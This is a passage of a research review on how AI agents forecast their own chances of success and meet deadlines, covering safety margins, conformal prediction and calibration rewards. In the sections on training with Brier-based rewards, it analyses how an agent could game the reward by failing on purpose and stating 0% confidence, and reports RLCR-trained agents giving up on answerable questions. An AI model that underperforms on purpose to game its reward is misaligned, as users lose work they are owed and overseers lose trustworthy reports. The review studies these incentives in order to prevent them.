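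Better memory and a preview of each action's result can help agents complete tasks with delays. Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026), in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, report that their system improved first-attempt success on the *Robotouille* tasks with delays by up to 37% over earlier methods. The system keeps a memory of earlier situations, which it also uses to alert the agent when it is repeating itself. An optional part uses the simulator's rules to show the agent the immediate result of each available action, an exact preview that an agent outside a simulator would rarely have.

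Neither kitchen test asked the agents whether they could still finish, so the results show how often agents run into time constraints but not whether they predict the failure.

### Plans that run to the end and still fail

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses the term *latent failure* for a mistake that doesn't block any action and so never produces an error message. For example, a robot slices raw chicken, then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every action works, but the salad is unsafe, and washing the board afterwards doesn't make it safe. An *immediate failure* does block an action, as when the robot tries to slice a lemon without holding a knife.

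Six models wrote plans for 100 cooking tasks. A program ran each plan in a simulated kitchen and tracked details such as contamination and whether the stove was on. Gemini 3 Flash had the most error-free plans, at 17%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 13% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 11%. Between 29% and 56% of each model's plans contained at least one latent failure.

The program counted some latent failures that would not ruin the meal, such as leaving the fridge open or the oven on after the food was ready. It also applied some safety rules that recipes do not usually include, such as washing eggshells before cracking them. The figures are therefore better evidence that models overlook side effects than that up to 56% of the meals would have been inedible.

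Lu and colleagues tried several ways to improve GPT-5.4's plans. In their main method, counterfactual foresight simulation, the model predicts how each action will change the kitchen, checks for hazards, and revises the action if necessary before moving on.

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Error-free plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
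| Review of the finished plan | 1.22 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Simulating ahead | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |
| Simulating ahead, without hazard checks | 0.69 | 1.13 | Not reported |
| Hazard checks only | 1.57 | 0.55 | Not reported |
| Feedback after every action (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |

Simulating ahead quadrupled the share of error-free plans. Claude Opus 4.6 improved by a similar amount, from 11% to 52%, but Llama 3.3 70B still produced no error-free plans. Predicting how the kitchen would change mostly prevented immediate failures. It did not reduce latent failures, which fell only when the model also looked for hazards. Part of the benefit may therefore come from telling the model that hazards matter, which the ordinary prompt may not have made clear.

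Feedback after every action nearly eliminated immediate failures, but latent failures rose by 78%. Lu and colleagues explain that the feedback does not reveal latent failures and that the extra actions create more opportunities for them. At least 84 of the 100 plans made with this feedback had no immediate failure but contained a latent one. An agent that took a lack of error messages as evidence of success would have been wrong about nearly all of them. The models did not give forecasts, so it is unknown whether they would have made this mistake.

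### Does carrying on mean the agent expects to succeed?

Agents may persist because their training and instructions favour it, not because they believe the task is feasible. Cheng and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give credit only for completing tasks. If an agent scores zero whether it gives up or fails, trying can't lower its score, even when its chance of success is 1%.

The incentive changes if a benchmark also gives a point for correctly declining an impossible task. Let $q$ be the probability that the task is solvable and $a$ the agent's chance of solving it if so. Trying earns $qa$ points on average and declining earns $1 - q$, so the agent should decline when

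$$q < \frac{1}{1 + a}.$$

A strong agent with $a = 0.775$ should decline when it thinks the task is less than 56% likely to be solvable, while a weak agent with $a = 0.125$ should decline below 89%.

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, 40 of the 50 tasks were solvable. GPT-4o solved 77.5% of these when told to think step by step. GPT-4o-mini, when simply asked for a plan, solved five (12.5%) and recognised one of the ten unsolvable tasks. It was therefore right on six tasks, while answering "unsolvable" every time would have been right on ten. But the model did not know how it would be scored or what share of the tasks was unsolvable, so its persistence in offering plans could reflect habit as well as overconfidence.

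Agents often ignored an explicit option to decline in both the formal puzzles and Cheng and colleagues' tasks. Lin and colleagues' models could also answer "impossible" at any turn but seldom did so until late in a failing run. The lack of a way to decline therefore can't explain these results. Persistence can't explain all the overconfidence either, because Barkan and colleagues' agents gave inflated probabilities even when the prompt prioritised accurate forecasts over success.

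The instructions still affect how models perform. GPT-4o completed many more recipes when Wu and colleagues told it to put feasibility first. Models could answer "unsolvable" in the formal puzzles, but the prompt for complete plans also told unsure models to "make the safest progress", which may have encouraged them to write a plan anyway.

It is unclear how much an explicit option to decline helps, because neither the formal puzzles nor Cheng and colleagues' tests included a matching condition without one. The option does make an agent's decision easier to score, since it distinguishes a refusal from an ordinary failure. It could also save tokens if the agent uses it early. In the formal puzzles, models almost never aborted solvable puzzles, which suggests that they could have declined more readily without giving up many solvable tasks, provided they could tell which tasks to decline.

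In a better test, the agent would estimate its probability of success before deciding whether to continue, and the reward for stopping would vary. This would distinguish a persistent agent, which continues despite estimating a 5% chance of success, from one that misjudges an impossible task as 90% likely to succeed. Changing the reward might be enough to stop the first agent, but the second would need a better estimate.

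## Building safety margins into plans

A plan can be possible and still be too tight to rely on. One remedy is a *safety margin*, which is time, money or other capacity that a planner holds back to cover delays and overruns. The crudest margins require no data, but more precise ones require records of similar tasks, a probability distribution for the delays, or firm limits on how long each delay can last.

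### Fixed buffers

The simplest margin is a fixed percentage. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a report for the UK Department for Transport, says that project estimators often add 10% to their costs and criticises the choice of percentage as arbitrary. Agent software uses similar rules. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (Mortezaagha and Rahgozar, 2026) describes a scheduler that divides work among several language models and assigns a task only to a model that can read at least 1.2 times the expected number of tokens.

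The same percentage buffer protects some plans much better than others. In the earlier ten-step plan without latency, a 30% buffer gives an 88% chance of finishing on time. With 100 such steps, the chance would be above 99%, because independent delays tend to average out over many steps. For a single five-minute step, the buffer is 90 seconds, which is too short for a retry, so the chance stays at 85%. Long plans lose much of their advantage if one cause, such as a slow server, delays every step.

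### Records of similar tasks

Reference-class forecasting replaces the arbitrary percentage with one from past projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects.
2. Work out the distribution of their results.
3. Use that distribution to predict the new project's result.

In the UK report's schedule data for 1,318 IT projects, the median overrun was 0% and the 80th percentile was 58%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of finishing a project on time would allow 79 weeks if the original estimate was 50. Adding only the median overrun would leave the schedule at 50 weeks, with about a 50% chance of finishing on time.

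The choice of class can matter more than the calculation. For the 36 UK projects in the data, the 80th percentile was 140%, which would turn 50 weeks into 120. The UK class is closer to a new British project, but 36 cases give only a rough estimate of a high percentile. *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, describes the same trade-off in a study of 52 projects. Matching on more properties made forecasts more accurate but left fewer projects to learn from, which made the results less reliable.

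Most of the reviewed comparisons favour reference classes over conventional estimates, especially early in a project. However, a study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to switch, possibly because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. Some critics argue that overruns come more from complexity and honest error than from optimism, and that a statistical correction does not address the causes.

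Agents can accumulate records in days, which gives them an advantage over railway builders. According to the UK report, 20 to 30 similar projects are enough for a useful reference class. Ouyang and colleagues' token forecaster needed about that many tasks of a new type to become more accurate than the agents' own estimates.

### A chance constraint

With a distribution of durations, a planner can choose how much risk to accept. A *chance constraint* requires the total time $T$ to stay within the deadline $D$ with a chosen probability:

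$$P(T \le D) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the plan must finish on time at least 90% of the time.

Hospitals face this problem when they schedule operating rooms. *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (2026) gives each operation several possible planned durations, each with its own chance of being exceeded, and the scheduler picks one. A longer slot is less likely to overrun but leaves less room for other patients.

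Adding a separate margin to each step can reserve far more time than the whole plan needs. Suppose a plan has ten steps whose durations are normally distributed, with a mean of 5 minutes and a standard deviation of 1 minute. Each step needs a margin of 1.28 minutes for a 90% chance of finishing on time, so adding ten of these margins brings the total to 62.8 minutes. But if the durations are independent, early finishes partly offset late ones, and 54.1 minutes gives the whole plan a 90% chance of finishing on time.

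| Time reserved | Basis | Chance if delays are independent | Chance if all steps run equally late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.1 min | 90% margin for the total, assuming independence | 90% | 66% |
| 62.8 min | 90% margin for each step | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| 73.3 min | 99% margin for each step | Over 99.9% | 99% |

The margin in the last row guarantees at least a 90% chance however the delays are related, because the chance that any of the ten steps exceeds its margin is at most 10 × 1%. This requires a margin of 23.3 minutes instead of 4.1.

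Agents' running times are hard to reduce to one number. *Presage* (2026) simulated a queue in which 60% of the agents were simple, 30% were moderately complex and 10% were complex. Long jobs blocked short ones, and even under the best existing scheduler, jobs took nearly twice as long to complete on average as under an ideal one that knew every running time in advance. *Presage* concludes that schedulers should use distributions of running times. However, the comparison measures the delay caused by not knowing the exact running times, and a distribution would remove only part of that delay.

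### Plans that survive every allowed delay

Robust planning needs no probabilities. The planner specifies a set of possible delays and looks for a plan that works for all of them. A common tool is the *simple temporal network*, which represents a schedule as events with limits on the time between them:

$$l \le t_y - t_x \le u.$$

A *simple temporal network with uncertainty* adds steps whose duration the planner can't choose. *The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty* (2012) defines such a step by its start, its end, and the shortest and longest time between them. The agent starts the step but can only observe when it ends, and by convention "nature" is said to set the duration.

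Suppose an agent has ten minutes to deliver a report in three steps:

| Step | Duration | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Download the figures ($d$) | 3 to 5 minutes | Nature |
| Build and check the report ($b$) | At least 3 minutes | Planner |
| Send it ($s$) | 1 to 2 minutes | Nature |

The schedule is safe if $d + b + s \le 10$ for every allowed $d$ and $s$. The slowest download and the slowest sending take 7 minutes together, so a planner who fixes $b$ in advance can allow only 3 minutes for building. The agent can then start building at minute 5 and sending at minute 8, however long the download and sending take within their allowed ranges. A network with a fixed timetable like this is *strongly controllable*. *Robust Local Search for Solving RCPSP/max with Durational Uncertainty* (2014) points out that such a timetable is useful when the planner can't observe exactly when the uncertain steps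 end.

An agent that can see when the download ends can set $b = 8 - d$, which gives it 5 minutes for checks after a fast download and 3 after a slow one.

Sometimes only this flexible approach works. Suppose the agent's access to the figures expires a minute after the download ends, so it must start building by then. Under a fixed timetable, the agent has to wait until minute 5 in case the download is slow, but if the download takes only 3 minutes, access expires at minute 4. Starting as soon as the download ends works every time. The network is then *dynamically controllable*, which *Proactive and Reactive Constraint Programming for Stochastic Project Scheduling with Maximal Time-Lags* (2024) defines as having a strategy that meets every limit regardless of how long the uncertain steps take. The strategy can use only information about what has already happened.

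A third property, *weak controllability*, requires a valid schedule for each combination of durations, assuming that the planner learns the durations beforehand, as *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (2019) explains. This is not enough for a real agent. If the agent had to alert a colleague exactly two minutes before the download ended, it could do so only if it knew the download time in advance.

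These guarantees depend on the limits being right. If the download might take 8 minutes, the worst case is 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 minutes, and no plan is safe. If the server might never respond, the agent has no worst case to plan for unless it sets a timeout and has a fallback.

The probabilistic version of the network replaces the limits with probability distributions. According to *Time Resource Networks* (2016), a 2014 solver by Fang and colleagues can handle arbitrary distributions. In the example, suppose the download takes 3 minutes with probability 0.6, 4 minutes with probability 0.25, 5 minutes with probability 0.1 and 8 minutes with probability 0.05. Sending takes 1 minute with probability 0.8 and 2 minutes otherwise.

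| Time fixed for building and checking | Chance of meeting the deadline |
|---|---|
| 3 min | 95% |
| 4 min | 93% |
| 5 min | 80% |

A chance constraint that requires a 90% chance of success allows 4 minutes for building and checking. An agent that adjusts its plan after the download can raise the chance of success to 95%, with 5 minutes for checks in most runs. Robust planning, which requires the plan to work for every delay in the range, would reject the task even though the task nearly always succeeds.

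The distribution of delays may also vary with the time of day. Linard, Gautier and colleagues (2024), in *Robust MITL planning under uncertain navigation times*, planned routes for robots in offices where corridors fill up at lunchtime. Their planner uses the probability of each delay at each hour to choose the route that leaves the most room for timing errors, and it revises the route as the robot moves.

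### A margin from 19 logged tasks

*Conformal prediction* can turn an agent's past errors into a margin without assuming any particular distribution. For tasks with time forecasts, it works like this:

1. Log $n$ finished tasks and divide each actual time by the forecast.
2. Sort the ratios. For coverage of $1 - \alpha$, take the $k$th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
3. Multiply each new forecast by that ratio.

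With 19 ratios and a target of 90%, $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$. If the 18th smallest ratio is 1.6, a 50-minute forecast becomes 80 minutes.

The method works because, if a new task resembles the logged ones, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the 19 logged ratios. The chance that it is no higher than the 18th-smallest logged ratio is therefore 18 in 20, or 90%. For 95% coverage, the planner would need to use the largest of the 19 ratios. For 99%, it would need at least 99 logged tasks.

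The 90% is an average over many possible logs. A margin based on a log of 19 tasks has about an 8% chance of covering fewer than 80% of new tasks, because the logged tasks may happen to be unusually quick. A longer log reduces this risk.

The ratio can also be below 1 if the agent tends to overestimate its running time. If the 18th ratio were 0.3, the method would reduce a 50-minute forecast to 15 minutes and free the other 35 for other work. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) applies a similar correction to the ranges that language models give for numerical answers. The coverage guarantee holds even if the original ranges are poor, but better ranges need smaller corrections.

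The key assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that new tasks don't differ systematically from the logged ones. Changing the model or a tool can violate this assumption. Suppose a new model gives the same forecasts but takes 50% longer. Every ratio of actual to forecast time rises by half, so the 50-minute forecast now needs an allowance of 120 minutes for 90% coverage, up from 80. The old allowance would cover only tasks that previously took less than about 1.07 times their forecast. After such a change, the agent needs a new log.

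Leaving out failed runs also makes the margin too small. A run that never finishes should be counted as having an infinite ratio. If 2 of the 19 runs never finished, the 18th smallest ratio is infinite, and no amount of extra time would give 90% coverage.

Even a valid margin can fail on the tasks where it matters most. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that average coverage can hide large differences between easy and hard cases. For example, if four-fifths of tasks are easy and the margin covers 98% of them, it could cover only 58% of the hard ones and still average 90%. Such a gap is likely if an agent forecasts about an hour for every task, because the long tasks will have the highest ratios of actual to forecast time. Separate margins for different types of task would help, but each type needs its own log.

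### Conformal methods for choosing actions

Language-model planners mostly use conformal prediction to decide what to do, not how long to allow. A well-known example is KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, describe how this kind of planner works:

1. At each step, the model gives every available action a confidence score.
2. The planner keeps all actions that score above a threshold.
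3. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the planner asks a person to choose, and it stops if the right action isn't among the options.

Suppose a robot has to put away a cup, and the threshold is 0.3. If the cupboard scores 0.55 and the dishwasher 0.35, the robot asks which one the user meant.

The planner sets the threshold from logged missions with known correct plans. It scores each mission by the step where the model gave the correct action the least confidence. With a 90% target, the guarantee therefore covers the whole plan. If it covered each step separately, the chance of getting ten independent steps right could be as low as 35%.

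A higher target makes the planner ask the user more questions. CoFineLLM tries to reduce them by training the model to separate the correct action from its closest alternative, with a penalty when both score above the threshold. Because training changes the model's scores, Wang and colleagues recalculate the threshold at regular intervals. A time margin also needs to be recalculated after a change of model. In simulated household-style grid worlds, their planner asked for help less often than planners fine-tuned in other ways.

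*SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) applies conformal prediction to driving. One language model proposes several paths, and another scores them. The conformal step then narrows these to a set that should contain at least one safe path with a chosen probability. If the remaining paths are similar, the car takes the one with the lowest predicted collision risk. If they differ widely, or none remains, a person takes over. Doula and colleagues report up to 70% fewer collisions than with earlier planners.

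They also claim that the path the car finally takes is safe with the same probability. This is a stronger claim than saying that the set contains a safe path, and it requires similar paths to be equally safe. Two paths half a metre apart may look alike even though only one misses a cyclist.

None of these methods guarantees that the agent will finish on time. A robot can choose every action correctly and still be late, and waiting for a person to answer a question adds to the delay.

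SafeMindAgent, the system in *SafeMind* (2025), comes closer to checking time limits. It checks the request, then the plan, then each action just before the robot carries it out, and this last check can send an unsafe action back for correction. In tests on hazardous household tasks, the system broke fewer safety rules than earlier agents and completed a similar share of tasks. But it counts time in steps. One rule requires the agent to add oil no more than two steps after turning on the stove, and two steps might take five seconds or, with a slow model, a minute.

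### Language-model planners with uncertain durations

Few planners combine a language model with durations that can vary. *A Temporal Planning Framework for Multi-Agent Systems via LLM-Aided Knowledge Base Management* (2025) uses a temporal network but gives each planned action a single duration. It checks that these timings are consistent, but not whether the plan would still work if an action were delayed.

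*PlanU* (2025) tested a planner that represents the value of each option as a distribution. One test had 45 travel tasks with random delays. Flights were on time 80.76% of the time, and a delay could ruin later parts of the trip. At that rate, two independent flights would both be on time 65% of the time. Another test had 10 online shopping tasks in which any web action that took over 10 seconds failed. The scores measured how complete and valid the plans were, not whether the planner predicted its chance of success.

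*AgentDecarbonizer* (Yan, Li and Liu, 2026) provides the closest example of a time margin for a working agent. The system delays an agent's work until cleaner electricity is available but tries to finish by the user's deadline. A small language model divides the task into phases and estimates a cautious duration for each. The system reserves the sum of these durations before the deadline and updates the estimate as the agent works. If too little time is left, it stops waiting for cleaner power.

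Yan and colleagues prove that a schedule meets its deadline if the actual running time is no longer than the estimate. They tested six workloads, built from 60 tasks and run with GPT-5.4. All six took less time than estimated and met deadlines of 3 to 24 hours.

The result is encouraging, but six workloads are too few to establish reliability. Even if each workload independently had a 39% chance of overrunning its estimate, all six would stay within their estimates about 5% of the time. The tests also replayed recorded runs, so a new run of the same task could take longer. The instruction to be cautious isn't tied to any particular probability, unlike a conformal margin. As with agents' own time forecasts, the shortest workloads had the most spare time.

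### Margins and replanning

An agent can change its plan when a delay occurs instead of reserving time for every possible delay. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) distinguishes three ways to revise a trip after a disruption: solve the whole problem again, reuse the structure of the old plan, or have a language model edit the itinerary directly.

Replanning doesn't always save time. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar compared a single initial plan with a scheduler that replanned after a failure, a new task, or a duration more than 25% off its estimate. In simulations of 20 workflows, the replanning scheduler took 123.2 seconds on average and the single plan took 98.5. The single plan was also 21.2 seconds faster on 80 new workflows.

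Much of the difference came from a budget rule. When the remaining money couldn't cover the remaining work, the replanning scheduler minimised overspending above all else. This sent many tasks to a free local model that was slow and could handle only one task at a time. A revised rule that weighed overspending against delay removed about 72% of the single plan's lead. The single plan was still 5.9 seconds faster, but the revised scheduler completed 1.3 percentage points more of the tasks. The results therefore show the risk of giving a replanner the wrong objective more than they count against replanning itself.

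The single plan was also fairly flexible. A task could start early if the tasks before it finished early, and the system retried failed attempts. An agent that followed a strict timetable would probably have done worse.

Spare money works as a safety margin only if the planner can't use it for something else. In the same simulations, each budget was 25% higher than the cost of the cheapest plan using paid models, but the scheduler could spend the difference on faster models from the start, and it went over budget in 38% of runs.

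Replanning requires an alternative plan and enough time to switch to it, and a margin can provide the time. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar's program usually took about 20 milliseconds to solve the schedule again, but in one 98-second run it spent a total of roughly 30 seconds doing so. A language model that needed 20 seconds to revise a plan could use up the last minute before a deadline in three revisions. Margins matter most when the agent can't undo a step or has already promised a finishing time. Replanning is more useful when the agent can notice a problem early and has another way to reach the goal.

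### The cost of caution

Tasks usually leave part of their safety margin unused. If tasks with a 50-minute forecast take 55 minutes on average and the agent reserves 80, about 31% of the reserved time is idle. The agent can recover some of that time by starting the next task early, unless that task depends on a fixed appointment.

Caution can also leave shared capacity unused. AI providers often limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute. Some use a "token bucket" that holds one minute's allowance and refills continuously. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar's scheduler never plans to use more than one minute's allowance in any 60 seconds. They prove that a bucket that starts full will accept every request scheduled this way if the token counts are right. But a full bucket can supply its contents plus another allowance as it refills, so it would accept up to twice as much in the first minute.

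Reserving too much time leaves fewer chances to wait for clean power, but Yan and colleagues' system still saved nearly as much carbon as a version that knew the true running times. Tight deadlines reduced the savings much more. Compared with starting immediately on the cleanest grid, the system cut emissions by 37.5% with a 24-hour deadline and 3.3% with a 3-hour deadline.

A margin can also make an agent refuse work it could have finished. With the conformal ratio of 1.6, an agent with a 50-minute forecast and a 60-minute deadline would decline the task. If 14 of the 19 logged ratios were 1.2 or lower, roughly 70% of such tasks would have finished on time.

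Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of how reference-class forecasts would have changed the decisions to build 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. The higher cost estimates would have prevented some loss-making dams, but also some worthwhile ones. Overall, the method would not have improved the projects' economic performance.

How large a margin should be depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose every minute of lateness costs $c_L$ and every unused minute costs $c_U$. Reserving one more minute is worthwhile until the expected saving equals the expected waste, which happens when

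$$P(T \le \text{time reserved}) = \frac{c_L}{c_L + c_U}.$$

If a minute of lateness is nine times as bad as an unused minute, the agent should reserve enough time for a 90% chance of finishing, which is 80 minutes in the conformal example. If the two are equally bad, it should reserve only the median time. A hard deadline requires a different calculation, because a report that misses it by one minute may be as worthless as one that misses it by an hour.

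## Training agents to report realistic chances

A user can correct an agent's forecasts by rescaling them or adding a safety margin, but training might teach the agent to give realistic forecasts itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. What it learns about its own chances therefore depends on whether the reward takes its forecasts into account.

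### Why a reward for success is not enough

Suppose an agent states a chance of success $q$, then succeeds ($y = 1$) or fails ($y = 0$). The usual reward is only $y$, so an agent that states 99% before a failure gets the same zero as one that states 10%. The agent's forecasts may still drift during training, but this reward does not favour more accurate ones. In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, the researcher Mehul Damani explains that a model trained this way "naturally learns to guess when it is unsure".

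The obvious remedy is to penalise the agent by its Brier score. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero when $q = p$, so an honest forecast gives the lowest average penalty for any fixed $p$. If the true chance is 40%, the average penalty is 0.24 for an honest forecast and 0.49 for a forecast of 90%.

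If an agent reports its true chance of success $p$, its expected Brier penalty is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when failure is certain. But an agent can usually change $p$, so it can get a perfect score by failing on purpose and stating 0%. Even an honest agent would score worse by improving its chance from 20% to 50%, because its expected penalty would rise from 0.16 to 0.25. This problem doesn't arise when the forecaster has no control over the outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026), for example, uses the Brier score alone to train agents that forecast real-world events.

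Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, removed the incentive to fail by rewarding success as well. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

$$R = y - (q-y)^2,$$

which has the expected value

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

An honest agent now earns $p^2$, which rises with its chance of success. Deliberate failure earns nothing, while an honest attempt with a 40% chance earns 0.16.

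If the Brier penalty is too large relative to the reward for success, an agent can score higher by failing on purpose. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, an honest agent whose chance of success is $p$ earns $p - \lambda p(1-p)$ on average, which is negative when $p < 1 - 1/\lambda$. An agent that deliberately fails and forecasts a zero chance of success scores zero. With $\lambda = 2$, deliberate failure is therefore the better choice when the chance of success is below 50%. The threshold rises when an agent makes many forecasts and the penalties are added up. If an agent received the full penalty ($\lambda = 1$) at each of 50 steps, earned one point for success and learned nothing new along the way, it would score higher by failing on purpose whenever its chance was below 98%. Averaging the penalties over the steps keeps the threshold from rising with the number of forecasts.

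The logarithmic score also rewards honesty for a fixed $p$, but its penalty has no upper limit. If success earns one point, an agent that reports its chances honestly will score higher on average by failing on purpose than by attempting a task with less than about a 65% chance of success. Damani and colleagues prove that no finite reward for success removes this problem completely.

### RLCR on single answers

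Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so that the model, Qwen2.5-7B, would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. The model gave an answer, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and stated its confidence. The table shows results on the original type of question and averages over six other sets.

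| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for success only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Success only, with a separate model judging the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR made the forecasts much more realistic with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Merely prompting the success-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

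A separate judge did nearly as well as RLCR on familiar questions, and on mathematics it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). RLCR's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar questions. But each test involved a single answer, so the model never had to predict the results of its own future actions.

### The same reward for agents that search

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of training to agents that use tools. They first measured how confident a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was in its wrong answers. On factual questions from the Natural Questions set, its average confidence when wrong rose from 88% without tools to 95% after training with a search tool. On competition mathematics problems, it fell from 97% without tools to 87% after training with a tool that runs code.

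Xuan and colleagues suggest that a search nearly always returns something, which an agent can mistake for support, while faulty code often produces an error message. The comparison also switches from facts to mathematics, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. Confidence of 87% in wrong answers is still far too high.

They then trained search agents with several rewards. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's results on Natural Questions.

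| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| RLCR with a third of the Brier penalty | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

RLCR produced by far the best forecasts, but its agent was little more than half as accurate as one trained for success alone. The RLCR agent's scores are what one would expect if it had forecast a 0% chance of success on about 69% of the questions and answered them all wrong, and forecast 100% on the rest and answered about 71% of those correctly. It had probably given up on many questions it could have learned to answer.

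This seems to contradict the proof that RLCR rewards success, but the expected reward can also be written as

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2 = 2pq - q^2.$$

An agent that has learned to state a 0% chance of success ($q = 0$) earns nothing by raising its actual chance $p$ unless it also raises $q$. The right policy still earns the most, but training may not find it. Xuan and colleagues describe the same weakness for individual answers, where correct and wrong answers both earn zero if given with 0% confidence.

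Reducing the Brier penalty to a third restores the incentive, because a correct answer then earns at least two-thirds of a point. Their margin-separated reward goes further:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if correct,} \\ -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer earns at least one point and a wrong answer never earns more than zero. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, this reward is the reduced Brier reward on a different scale. With both weights at 0.5, it equals the version with a third of the penalty, multiplied by 1.5. If the weights differ, stating the true chance of success no longer maximizes the agent's expected reward. With $\beta_2$ twice $\beta_1$, an agent with a 50% chance does best by stating 33%. The small differences between the last two rows of the table may therefore reflect the choice of weights or random variation more than a new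 principle.

Larger models also lost accuracy under RLCR. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-4B fell from 45.7% to 28.5%. Qwen2.5-7B improved there but fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on a set of unfamiliar questions. *UCPO*, a training method for mathematical and general tasks, also addresses the problem of models exploiting rewards for uncertainty. It compares confident and uncertain answers separately, so that neither kind gains an automatic advantage.

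With the safer rewards, the 3-billion-parameter model still had a calibration error of about 0.3. Rescaling could probably reduce this error further, but it could not have produced the rise in AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70.

### Scoring each step against the final outcome

For a plan with many steps, the relevant forecast is whether the whole attempt will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to make that forecast at every step. The study appeared in October 2026. Its method builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces whatever did better than the group's average:

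1. At each step, the agent chooses an action and states the chance, from 0 to 100, that the attempt will eventually succeed.
2. When the attempt ends, its outcome becomes the label for all its steps.
3. Each forecast $c$ earns $1 - (c - y)^2$, so a forecast of 80% earns 0.96 if the attempt succeeds and 0.36 if it fails.
4. The update favours steps from successful attempts and steps with better forecasts than the group's average.

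Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B offline, on recorded attempts. The model read each attempt up to a given step and produced an action and a forecast, but its actions had no effect. The attempts came from ALFWorld, text adventures in TextWorld, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Step number and output length alone | Trained forecasts with those two factors removed |
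|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Training improved the forecasts in all three environments, but in two of them a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success better. The formula works because successful and failed attempts differ in length. For example, if successful attempts end by step 10 and failed ones continue to step 50, an attempt still running at step 30 will fail, but a prediction made that late doesn't help much.

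The last column shows that the agent had learned more than the two factors. With them removed, the untrained forecasts were close to chance, but the trained ones were not. The WebShop figures are less certain because that test had only about 20 successful cases.

The form of the forecasting reward made little difference to AUROC on WebShop. Six versions scored between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without a forecasting reward. One of the six penalised the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which encourages an agent to state 0% or 100% instead of its true chance of success. That version could still score well because AUROC measures only how well the forecasts rank successes above failures.

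### Live training and the base rate

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts at ALFWorld tasks. Across four versions of the reward, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Task success stayed at about 20%, so there was no sign that the agent was failing on purpose. Calibration did not improve in a control agent that was rewarded for success and for stating its confidence in the right format.

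Much of this gain came from learning that success was rare. Failed attempts were longer, so only about 5% of all steps came from successful ones. The agent's average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. After training, its Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054. Forecasting the average success rate at every step would have given scores in the same range.

Part of the remaining overconfidence may come from the reward. In two versions, Hathidara added a small bonus for forecasts near 50% to keep them from collapsing to 0 or 100. With the ordinary Brier reward, that bonus gives a forecast of 18% the highest expected reward when the true chance is 5.7%. The forecasts of the agent trained this way averaged 16%.

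The first three steps better test whether the agent learned more than the average success rate. On these steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, while the control reached 0.71. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. These forecasts could help a user decide which attempts to supervise, though the intervals around those success rates were wide.

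### Hard tasks are easier to spot than bad attempts

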